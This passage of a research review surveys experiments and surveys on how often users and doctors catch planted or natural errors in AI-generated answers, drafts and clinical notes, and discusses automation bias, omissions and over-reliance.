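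The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study didn't need to be more suspicious to find the error, because the list of answers made it obvious. They had to decide how far to overrule the grader, and who they thought the grader was matters for that decision. The study compared AI with a fellow teacher, whose harshness they may have felt freer to correct. An AI label may have less influence when the alternative is an unnamed author, as it was for some of Flores Cruz's readers.

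Only Goulas and colleagues varied the direction of the error. A strict grade can look rigorous, and people may expect rigor from a machine. Reviewers might defer in the same way to an AI draft that overstates a risk, but not to one that plays down a risk. Experiments on grades can't show whether this holds for prose.

An AI label will probably make people spend somewhat more time on work they would otherwise have attributed to a person, especially if the work is complicated. Present evidence does not give employers good reason to expect that the label will help reviewers catch a larger share of the errors in written text. A label is more likely to help if reviewers also have something to check the work against, such as the prompt, which several of Khojah and colleagues' participants used as a requirement.

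A label can make even less difference in much everyday review, because the reviewer already knows where the text came from. Labeling notes as written by an AI scribe would give new information to a doctor who inherits them from a colleague, but not to the doctor who used the scribe.

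## How often do ordinary users catch planted errors?

Ordinary users can miss most of the errors in an AI answer when nobody mentions mistakes, even if the information they need to spot them is on the screen. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people evaluated an AI assistant's advice on everyday decisions. Two out of three answers broke a requirement displayed beside the answer. Participants pointed out about a third of these errors in their written requests for changes.

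### Answers that break a stated requirement

Each participant worked through three of six scenarios, such as renting an apartment in Chicago or arranging a dinner for six. A brief listing three requirements stayed on the screen. The assistant's answer was about 200 words, with one paragraph for each of three decisions. Zheng and colleagues had used language models to prepare correct and incorrect versions of the paragraphs. Everyone saw one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement. Participants had instructions to evaluate the answers against the requirements and their own preferences, with no mention of errors.

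In one scenario, participants had to choose a smart lock that met several requirements, including installation within one week. The correct answer advised people to install the lock themselves, which they could do within five days. The wrong version gave the same advice but added that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. A reader could catch this error by comparing the delivery time with the one-week limit. Catching other errors required simple arithmetic. In another scenario, a New York hotel room had to cost less than $360 including mandatory fees, and the assistant recommended one for $339 plus a $45 fee, a total of $384.

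Half of the participants received their answers straight away. The assistant first asked the other half two clarifying questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves or pay someone to do it, and based its answer on their choices. The questions did not concern the requirements, so an answer could suit a participant's preferences and still break a requirement.

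| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Errors pointed out in writing | 38% | 30% |
| Errors participants later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% |

A typical reader needs about 50 seconds for 200 words. People who had answered questions therefore had time to read the answer once but little time to compare it with the brief. They spent another minute on the next page, where they chose what to change while the answer was still visible. This group spent about as long reviewing correct answers as wrong ones, unlike people in the eye-tracking studies, who looked more at wrong advice.

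The differences in acceptance and review time were statistically significant, but those in the last two rows could be due to chance. People who had answered questions also accepted more of the correct answers, so they may have been more willing to accept any answer. If we treat every request for changes as a flag, sensitivity was about 0.6 without the questions and 0.7 with them, while response bias rose from 0 to 0.4. These figures are rough because many people asked for changes that had nothing to do with errors. Answers that followed people's preferences also gave them fewer reasons to ask for changes.

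The location of the error mattered too. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted an answer with an error in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. They pointed out 23% of the errors in parts it had asked about and 37% of the others. Answering a question about installation may have made that decision feel settled, or the paragraph may have seemed right because it followed a choice the participant had just made. The experiment could not separate these explanations. People who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check the answers, although they did not report significantly more trust in the assistant.

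### Noticing an error and acting on it

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on AI errors and points out that nearly all such studies measure whether people relied on a wrong answer, while few measure whether people doubted it. Zheng and colleagues' study is useful because it recorded what people changed, what they wrote and what they said they had noticed.

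People can reject an answer and still miss the error in it. Without clarifying questions, participants left the wrong paragraph alone in 57% of the wrong answers. This includes 39% that they accepted in full and 18% where they asked for a change somewhere else. A company that counted every rejected draft as a successful review would therefore overestimate how many errors its reviewers caught.

At the end of the study, Zheng and colleagues explained both errors to each participant and asked whether they had noticed them. Participants said they had noticed 45% of the errors, although they had pointed out only 34% in writing. Some may have overestimated what they had noticed once the errors were explained. They had left the wrong paragraph unchanged 24% of the time when they said they had noticed the error, 90% when they said they had only suspected a problem, and 92% when they said they had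 noticed nothing. Participants who suspected a problem could have checked the brief, which was right beside the answer.

Of the 180 participants in Zheng and colleagues' study, 143 said that in their daily use of AI they always or often compared options and checked details themselves. Yet these 143 pointed out at most about 43% of the errors they saw, a figure that assumes the other 37 participants pointed out none. In an American survey from May 2025 (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*), about 75% of those who answered a question about checking also said they did it at least some of the time.

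Some participants checked the sources, using a button on each paragraph that opened them. They used these buttons for 46% of answers without clarifying questions and 37% of answers with them. But the sources could not expose the errors, because the wrong paragraphs matched their sources. For example, the source for the smart lock would have confirmed that the bracket took two weeks, but only the brief showed that two weeks was too long.

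Factual errors may be much harder to catch than broken requirements. In a pilot study, 21 people each evaluated a correct answer, an answer that broke a requirement, and an answer that contradicted one of its sources. Six people identified the broken requirement, and only one identified the factual error. With so few people, chance could explain the gap, but we would expect the factual error to be harder to catch because it required a comparison with a source. Zheng and colleagues left factual errors out of the main study because they feared that almost nobody would catch them, making it hard to compare the two groups. The main result, that people pointed out about a third of the errors, therefore applies to errors that are relatively easy to check.

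### What over-reliant users do on screen

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for habits that go with over-reliance, which catch rates alone don't show. They recruited 77 people from two universities to complete three kinds of task with a chatbot based on GPT-4, with 15 minutes for each attempt. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include particular errors and to defend them if anyone objected.

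| Task | Planted errors | Over-reliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking with plausible reasons | How much worse the person's ranking was with the chatbot than without it |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | Share of the 11 errors that ended up in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Share of the 20 errors that ended up in the plan |

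For the ranking task, Liu and colleagues compared each participant's list with one by experts. The experts ranked matches last because the moon has no oxygen for them to burn, but the chatbot ranked them third, so anyone who copied its placement was 12 places off. The researchers averaged these distances over the list and subtracted the average for a ranking the same person had made without the chatbot. They then rescaled the results so that the smallest difference in the group became 0 and the largest became 1. People ranked the items significantly worse with the chatbot than without it. However, the rescaled scores only compare participants with one another and don't measure how many errors each person caught.

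The other two scores are not catch rates either. A participant whose summary leaves out the purpose of sneezing gets credit for avoiding the chatbot's error about it, even if she never noticed the error.

A browser extension recorded participants' clicking, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and deleting, and any pauses longer than three seconds. Liu and colleagues cut these logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, starting a new window every second. They described each action with 37 numbers for features such as its type, its timing and the length of any copied text. Then they trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data into a short code and rebuild the original from it. Windows with similar sequences of actions should get similar codes, so a clustering algorithm could group them.

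This procedure produced 154 groups of similar behaviour. Liu and colleagues gave every window its participant's over-reliance score for the whole task. They kept 54 groups whose scores were consistent between the data used to form the groups and data set aside for testing. In 18 of these, the scores were significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data. They then read typical sequences from these groups, along with participants' accounts of their strategies, and described five patterns.

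| Behaviour | With high over-reliance | With low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting (trip) | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without edits | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Starting the task (summary and trip) | No sign of careful reading at the start | Reading the task page before turning to the chatbot |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Returning to its answer for each item | Reading its answer, then ranking the items alone |
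| Editing (summary) | Scrolling quickly and pasting long passages | Changing particular words and phrases |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Pausing, questioning the chatbot, then accepting its answer | Pattern not found |

Only nine people fit the last pattern, but it resembles what happened when users in Zheng and colleagues' study became suspicious. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another described discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". Both had reason to doubt the answer, but they raised their doubts with the same chatbot that had made the error and had been instructed to defend it.

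These patterns are correlations, because Liu and colleagues did not assign people to either paste whole sections or edit. Someone who is short of time or uninterested in the task might both paste more and check less. Spotting an error could also be what prompts a person to edit. Part of the link also comes from the scoring, because pasting a paragraph with three errors into a travel plan adds three errors to the count.

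The dataset is also smaller than it looks, because a 15-minute task yields nearly 900 overlapping ten-second windows, all with the same person's score. After the researchers removed incomplete logs, each task had between 60 and 70 participants. The patterns could help a company decide which sessions to review more closely, but we don't know whether making users read the task first would reduce the number of errors they accept.

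### Search results beside the answer

Access to other sources does not guarantee that people will catch more errors. Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, asked 15 students to judge ChatGPT's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about Alzheimer's disease. ChatGPT answered two incorrectly, saying that people have, in rare cases, recovered from the disease and that tremor is common in people who have it. The students judged the answers first using only their own knowledge, then again with ten Google results beside each one.

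| | Alone | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 39 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted, out of 28 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With search results, students took twice as long and accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. The drop in how often they rejected wrong answers narrowly missed statistical significance and was based on only two questions. All the students used the search results in the second round, so they may have found the answers more believable because they had already seen them.

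Huang and Hong counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection. In the first round, students rejected wrong answers 15 times, but they called the answer incorrect only three of those times and said they were unsure the other 12. Some students may thus have gone from not knowing to believing something false. Huang and Hong write in their introduction that participants identified incorrect answers about 70% of the time, but the 70% in their results is the share of correct answers that students accepted.

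Skimming the search results was not enough to tell whether an answer was correct. The results about tremor, for example, mentioned Parkinson's disease but did not clearly explain how its symptoms differ from those of Alzheimer's. Students who opened more links rejected more wrong answers (a correlation of 0.63), but the average student opened only about 20 links for 30 questions. The correlation is weak evidence that opening more links helps, since students who already had doubts may have opened more of them.

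The answers came from GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind today's chatbots. Newer models would probably get both questions right, so people would see such errors less often now. The model's age matters less for how people respond to a wrong answer once they see it. Huang and Hong call the two errors intentional but don't explain how they produced them.

### Which catch rates can be compared?

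Participants identified 29% of the broken requirements in Zheng and colleagues' pilot and 34% in their main study. This is the fairest comparison because both studies used the same kind of scenario and error. The similar results are reassuring, although the pilot figure comes from only 21 people.

In Rejc's headset experiment, people with a correct manual beside them followed 39% of the wrong instructions, while Zheng and colleagues' participants left 57% to 66% of the wrong paragraphs unchanged. But unlike Zheng and colleagues' participants, Rejc's were handling real parts and may have realised that an instruction was wrong when they tried to follow it.

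The fact-checkers in Sun and colleagues' study judged one claim at a time and rejected 82% of the wrong advice. They did much better than Zheng and colleagues' participants, who had to weigh three recommendations against three requirements and their own tastes. People may catch more errors when a task asks for a verdict on each statement, but these two studies differ in too many other ways to show it. Huang and Hong's students also gave verdicts, but some of their 15 rejections may have been guesses.

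### What planted errors distort

Natural errors are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models, and are expensive to label, according to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which presents a test for error-detection software. Planted errors avoid these problems but differ from natural ones in several ways.

Planted errors are usually far more common than real ones. Two-thirds of the answers in Zheng and colleagues' study contained an error. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), a chatbot gave 199 people wrong answers to half of their six questions. People who keep seeing errors may become more cautious. In an experiment with diagrams rather than text, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varied an AI tool's error rate between 10% and 50% and found that people used the tool less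 after seeing more errors.

Rare errors may also be easier to miss. When people look for something rare, they overlook a larger share of it than when it is common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this effect in people who label images, such as images of blood cells. If it also applies to reading, people will catch a smaller share of errors as AI systems improve and errors become rarer.

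Users who catch a smaller share of errors are not necessarily worse off if their assistant also makes fewer. Suppose an assistant makes an error in 67 of 100 answers and its users catch a third of those errors, so about 45 get through. If a better assistant makes one error in 100 answers and nobody catches it, only one gets through. To estimate how many mistakes will reach customers, an employer therefore needs to know the assistant's error rate as well as the catch rate.

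Planted errors may be unusually easy to recognise, because researchers need to be sure that they are errors. In Zheng and colleagues' study, two researchers checked that each wrong paragraph broke exactly one requirement, and each contained the detail that revealed the error, such as the two-week wait for the bracket. If a real assistant failed to account for the deadline, its answer might not mention the delivery time, and then the user could not catch the problem by comparing the answer with her requirements. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues set out to plant omissions.

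Artificial errors can differ from natural ones in less obvious ways too. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of software that detects errors, warns that good results on artificial errors may not carry over to a model's own mistakes. The same may be true of people. As a compromise, researchers can withhold information that a model needs, so that it makes more mistakes of its own. They don't have to write these errors, but they still have to find and label each one.

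Participants also have less to lose than real users. Zheng and colleagues promised an extra £0.20 for careful answers, but paid it to everyone who finished and passed the attention checks, whether or not they caught any errors. Liu and colleagues warned that they might reduce the pay of people who did not take the tasks seriously, but no participant was actually going to take the trip to Copenhagen. Someone spending their own $360 on a hotel may remember the limit better than someone who has just read it in a brief. A professional who signs a faulty draft may be held responsible for it.

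Other features of these experiments probably make people more careful than usual. Zheng and colleagues told participants to compare the answers with the requirements and made participants stay on the page for at least 20 seconds. Blanchard and colleagues note that people who consult a company's chatbot are usually trying to get something done, not to judge whether its statements are true. It is unclear whether the low stakes or the added prompting affects catch rates more, because field studies are rare.

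Users also differ widely in how often they check, which an average catch rate doesn't show. Yazan and colleagues let participants look things up elsewhere and logged the websites they visited. Some checked the chatbot's answers regardless of the question, while others never checked. A catch rate of 50% could mean that every user catches half of the errors, or that half of the users catch them all and the rest catch none. In the second case, reminders to check wouldn't help the users who already catch every error.

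## Do professionals catch errors in AI drafts they must approve?

Doctors also miss most of the planted errors in AI drafts, even when the errors could endanger a patient. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-written draft reply. The doctors came from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. They could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

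- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each of the four errors. The average doctor missed two-thirds of them, according to the paper's summary, and only one doctor corrected all four. Together, these figures imply that about 13 to 15 doctors missed each error, so a misspelled medicine and a child's medical emergency got through about equally often.

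Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four more must therefore have edited each draft and left the error in.

In a survey after the task, 19 of the 20 doctors agreed that the drafts were helpful, 18 that they were trustworthy and 15 that they were safe to use. Fourteen considered them accurate. Those opinions are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error and a doctor who overlooks an error has no reason to think less of the tool. A hospital therefore can't judge the safety of a drafting tool by asking its users whether they are satisfied. Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant.

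The catch rates are rough because the study included only 20 doctors. Five flagged the mishandled ketoacidosis, which is consistent with a true rate of 9% to 49% among similar doctors. All of them worked from drafts, so we also can't tell from the study how many would have missed the emergency when writing their own reply.

Doctors may be pickier about AI drafts when they are writing to real patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a health system where clinicians used 17.5% of the AI drafts at first, and 35.8% in a follow-up that included nurses. They used 2.6% with little or no editing. In two other health systems, clinicians used 12% and 20% of the drafts. Biro and colleagues' simulation may therefore overstate how often a faulty draft reaches a patient. But a doctor can discard a draft because it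 is too long or too cheerful, without noticing that it is also wrong.

Errors that doctors miss could harm patients. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors assessed GPT-4's replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients and judged that about 7% posed a risk of severe harm or death. Correcting drafts also takes time. In another study they reviewed, doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in the drafts can give doctors more editing to do.

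### Where checking worked

Professional checking can remove nearly all serious errors from a text. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8%, but most of the improvement came before a doctor reviewed the note. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, presents these figures as a reduction in the errors themselves and attributes it to human review.

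Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016 at two American health organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. To find the errors at each stage, the researchers made their own transcript of each recording, playing it repeatedly and at different speeds, and compared every version of the note with that transcript. Two doctors decided which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

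| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist's edits | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the doctor's signature | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The transcriptionists reduced clinically significant errors by 91%. The doctors then reduced those that remained by about half, and the remaining errors of all kinds by 29%. These figures don't show that doctors are worse at checking, because the transcriptionists had already corrected the easier errors. But the doctor's step resembles approving an AI draft, and a clinic that uses an AI scribe may have no transcriptionist.

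The transcriptionists also had advantages that a doctor with an AI draft usually lacks. Editing was their job, and they worked with the recording. By contrast, many doctors must have been checking against a faded memory, because half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for the doctor's signature, and one waited 146 days. Many of the software's errors were conspicuous, such as "neck veins are evaluated" where the doctor had said "follow up in 3 to 5 days". A language model is more likely to write a plausible sentence that is wrong.

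Some doctors seem to have signed notes without reading them closely. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Noticing these marks takes no medical knowledge, but sixteen of the signed notes still contained them. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

Even people whose only task is to find errors overlook some. Zhou and colleagues had two annotators independently mark the errors in a sample of 33 notes. Each missed about 22% of the errors the other had marked, although most disagreements were about minor changes to ordinary words.

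### Why omissions are harder to catch

An omission leaves no wrong word to notice, so a reviewer has to check the draft for each important point in the source, or in her memory of it. She also has to decide which missing details matter, because a consultation contains far more than a note should include.

An example from Zhou and colleagues shows how easily reviewers can miss an omission. A doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "as needed" for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it. The result looked like a normal prescription, but a patient following it would take the drug around the clock.

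Omissions seem to be common in AI notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite research that found invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions affecting 3.45% of transcript sentences. Assessors judged 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Omissions were therefore less likely to be dangerous than inventions, but there may have been more of them.

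It is hard to be more exact because people disagree about what a note should contain. In one audit of five AI scribes, 76.3% of the errors were omissions. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three scribes in actual use, found a much smaller share, even though it searched specifically for omissions. Of the 1,284 possible omissions it found, only 6.1% were confirmed in a verification step, compared with 24.6% of possible fabrications. An auditor can show that a statement has no basis in the recording, but whether a missing detail is an error depends on how much detail the note needs.

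There is little direct evidence that reviewers catch fewer omissions than false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can find omissions in clinical notes, compares the published results for people. In Biro and colleagues' study, doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the other errors. The study is a weak test of the difference because it included only four errors. The omissions also concerned emergencies that doctors learn to recognise, and the patient's message described the symptoms.

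The same comparison includes two studies with higher catch rates. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports where the surrounding text showed that something was missing, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%. These results fit the idea that omissions are easier to catch when reviewers can see signs of them. But the studies used different texts and reviewers, so we can't tell from them how much the source document helped.

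Doctors could also find omissions more easily by deciding in advance what to look for. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that the scribes it tested most often left out the patient's social and psychological circumstances, normal findings, and symptoms the patient had reported. It suggests that doctors who can't check everything should focus on these. Such a list would remind the doctor in the chest-pain example to check the draft against what her patient told her, but it wouldn't help her notice that an unusual detail was missing if she had forgotten it.

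### Reviewing a draft and taking advice

Checking a record differs from judging advice. The doctor who reviews an AI scribe's note was at the consultation, so she once knew whether the patient took a blood thinner. When an AI suggests a diagnosis, she may never have known the correct one and has to work it out. Some drafts require both tasks. To correct the reply about the child with ketoacidosis, the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study had to make the diagnosis that the AI had missed.

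*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use the advice and conventional reference sources.

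Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's unmodified advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against each, choosing the best one, and proposing next steps. Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received.

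| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three cases, the share of correct first-choice diagnoses in those cases fell by about 29 percentage points before adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the advice may have been larger.

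The training did not prevent wrong advice from lowering the doctors' scores, even though they were free to ignore it. But all 44 had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It also had no group without AI. The comparison group received correct advice on the same three cases, which may explain some of the gap in scores. A doctor who spotted every error and ignored the advice could still have scored lower than one who got the right answer from ChatGPT.

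### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and harms of AI assistance separately. They built CORA, an AI system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question on their own, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their answer.

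The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right. Some of the corrections may have come from a second look at the question, since every doctor answered alone first.

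The doctors' results depended heavily on whether they thought a cited passage supported CORA.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors in this study compared the AI's answer with a source, yet in 15 cases they abandoned a correct answer after deciding that a source supported the wrong one. A passage can be about the right disease or drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues warn that citing such a passage may be more dangerous than citing nothing, because it makes an unsupported answer look verifiable.

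That warning is based on small numbers, and the researchers didn't control which passages looked convincing. Doctors who had already been persuaded by CORA's answer may have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to rate the two separately. An experiment that paired the same wrong answer with better and worse citations could show whether better citations make doctors more likely to accept it.

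The study's figures imply that CORA answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying every answer. They caught some of its errors but lost more by rejecting correct answers. However, the AI did better on this exam than the people checking it, and the researchers had included only questions that passed CORA's own check for sufficient evidence, which may have raised its score. With a less accurate system, copying every answer could have been worse than ignoring the system.

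CORA's doctors had another advantage over people who review drafts, because they committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgment. Someone who reviews a draft nearly always sees the AI's version first, so doctors may resist errors in drafts less often than they resisted CORA's.

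### Does expertise protect reviewers?

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but most of the evidence comes from diagnosis rather than from reviewing text. In the mammography study that Sánchez describes, wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less than beginners, but still misled them often.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* comes closer to testing how people read AI text, because its participants, who were radiology residents, read written descriptions of breast-imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model. The odds of automation bias were about 91% lower among residents at the higher of two training levels (odds ratio 0.09). Only 20 residents took part, so the true effect could be much smaller.

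Inexperienced people may also have trouble recognising good advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested medical students and doctors on ear infections, using invented AI advice that was right 86% of the time. The students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely to follow wrong advice and also the most likely to stick to a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. Telling them to trust the AI less would therefore have reduced the first kind of mistake but probably increased the second.

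Yet AI support also seemed especially useful to inexperienced clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. Across all participants, accuracy was 62.5% when the system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. A hospital that gave such a tool only to its most experienced staff would reduce the risk of over-reliance, but would withhold it from the people it might help most.

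Chanda and colleagues found that CORA improved average accuracy at every level of experience. Twenty of their 46 doctors had at least ten years' experience after residency, but the researchers don't report whether these doctors were better at resisting CORA's errors. The whole study included only 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, too few to compare levels of experience reliably.

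In checking drafts, the kind of expertise probably matters as much as the amount. Zhou and colleagues' transcriptionists had no medical degrees, but they specialized in comparing text with speech and removed most of the serious errors. A doctor's training is little help in catching a plausible mistake about one patient, because even with thirty years of practice she can't work out from general medical knowledge whether the patient she saw this morning takes a blood thinner.

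## What do surveys, usage records and public mistakes show about checking at work?

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff at a large teaching hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Those who regularly used chatbots to write medical documents said they checked, on average, about 70% of the drafts line by line. Unlike the experiments with planted errors, the survey concerns people's real documents. But the 70% is their own estimate, and nobody compared the documents with the patients' records.

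### Seven drafts in ten

Between January and March 2026, the researchers invited 315 doctors, nurses and public health specialists to take part and analysed the answers of 126. Fifty-six of the 126 had used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week over the previous three months. Nearly all of them used ChatGPT, mostly for referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries. The next clinician often relies on these documents without having seen the patient in hospital.

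Most users seem to check the majority of their drafts and let some through unchecked. The standard deviation of their answers was 17.5 percentage points. It would have been about 46 if 70% of the users checked every draft and the rest checked none.

Thirty-six of the 56 (64%) had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment or safety if it had entered the record. They were not asked how many such errors they had seen, so the survey gives no error rate. The other 20 may have had better drafts, or may have missed the errors.

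Users who trusted AI's accuracy more reported checking fewer drafts (correlation −0.31, 95% confidence interval −0.53 to −0.06). Those who had seen a clinically relevant error reported checking 74.1% of drafts, compared with 63.5% among those who had not. Both links could run in either direction. Seeing an error may make people check more, but people who check more will also find more errors. Similarly, people who rarely check may keep trusting the tool because they never see it fail.

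Stoiacovici and colleagues offer two explanations for the unchecked 30%. One is complacency, or relying on the tool more than its accuracy justifies. The other is that experienced users concentrate on the tasks and passages where they expect errors and skim the rest. The survey results fit either explanation, and they don't show whether the unchecked drafts entered the record unchanged.

An audit could show how well people choose which AI-generated text to check. Suppose a doctor drafts 100 letters with a chatbot, ten of them contain a serious error, and she checks 70. If she picks the 70 at random, she will skip about three of the faulty letters. If she is good at judging which letters are risky, she might skip only one. If she skips the long letters at the end of a shift, she might miss five. An auditor would need to compare the error rate in the letters she skipped with the rate in those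 she checked.

The users' attitudes fit selective checking somewhat better than blind trust. Their trust averaged 44 on a scale of 0 to 100, and 73% were concerned about factual errors. Only about one in five knew of any hospital guidance on generative AI, so most had to decide for themselves what to check.

### Confidence and effort

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, also found that people who are more confident in AI report scrutinizing its work less. The 319 respondents, who all used generative AI at work at least once a week, described 936 tasks they had done with it and said they had thought critically in 555 of them (59%).

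Critical thinking here includes setting a goal, rewriting a prompt and adjusting the tone of an email, as well as verification. When the 319 participants described what they had done, 114 mentioned comparing the AI's output with outside sources, and 23 mentioned checking the sources the AI cited. Others may have done either without mentioning it.

For each task, participants rated three kinds of confidence on a five-point scale. They also rated how using AI had changed the effort of evaluating and checking quality, from −2 (much less effort than without AI) to +2 (much more).

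| One more point of confidence in | Odds of reporting critical thinking | Reported effort of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | 50% lower | 0.23 lower |
| One's own ability to do the task | 30% higher | 0.10 higher |
| One's ability to evaluate the output | 36% higher | No clear change |

Halving the odds would lower a 60% chance of critical thinking to 43%. Confidence in the AI for the particular task mattered more than general trust in AI, which had no clear link with whether people reported thinking critically.

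These results do not show that confident people were wrong to check less. They may have felt confident because the AI was good at that task, and Lee and colleagues did not assess whether the output was correct. People also reported that AI reduced the effort of evaluation in 55% of the tasks where they rated it and increased it in 16%, but "less effort" is hard to interpret. As the researchers point out, people might report less effort because the AI helped them think, because they left the thinking to the AI, because they thought less, or because the whole task felt easier.

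The survey may have raised the number of people who reported critical thinking. Before they answered, participants read examples of it, such as verifying the accuracy of code. The examples helped them understand the question but also showed them what a conscientious user does.

Participants' reasons for not thinking critically are perhaps more useful, because people have little to gain by admitting to them. Eighty-three described trusting or relying on the AI, 58 had trouble judging its output, 55 considered the task trivial and 44 lacked time. Microsoft Research, where most of the survey's authors work, later summarised the findings as showing that people review AI output less critically when the stakes seem low. Eleven participants said that checking wasn't their job. One, who wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT, said that "verification and rewriting is handled by another part of the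 team", which is sensible if that part of the team knows the text hasn't been checked.

### Drafts that staff discard

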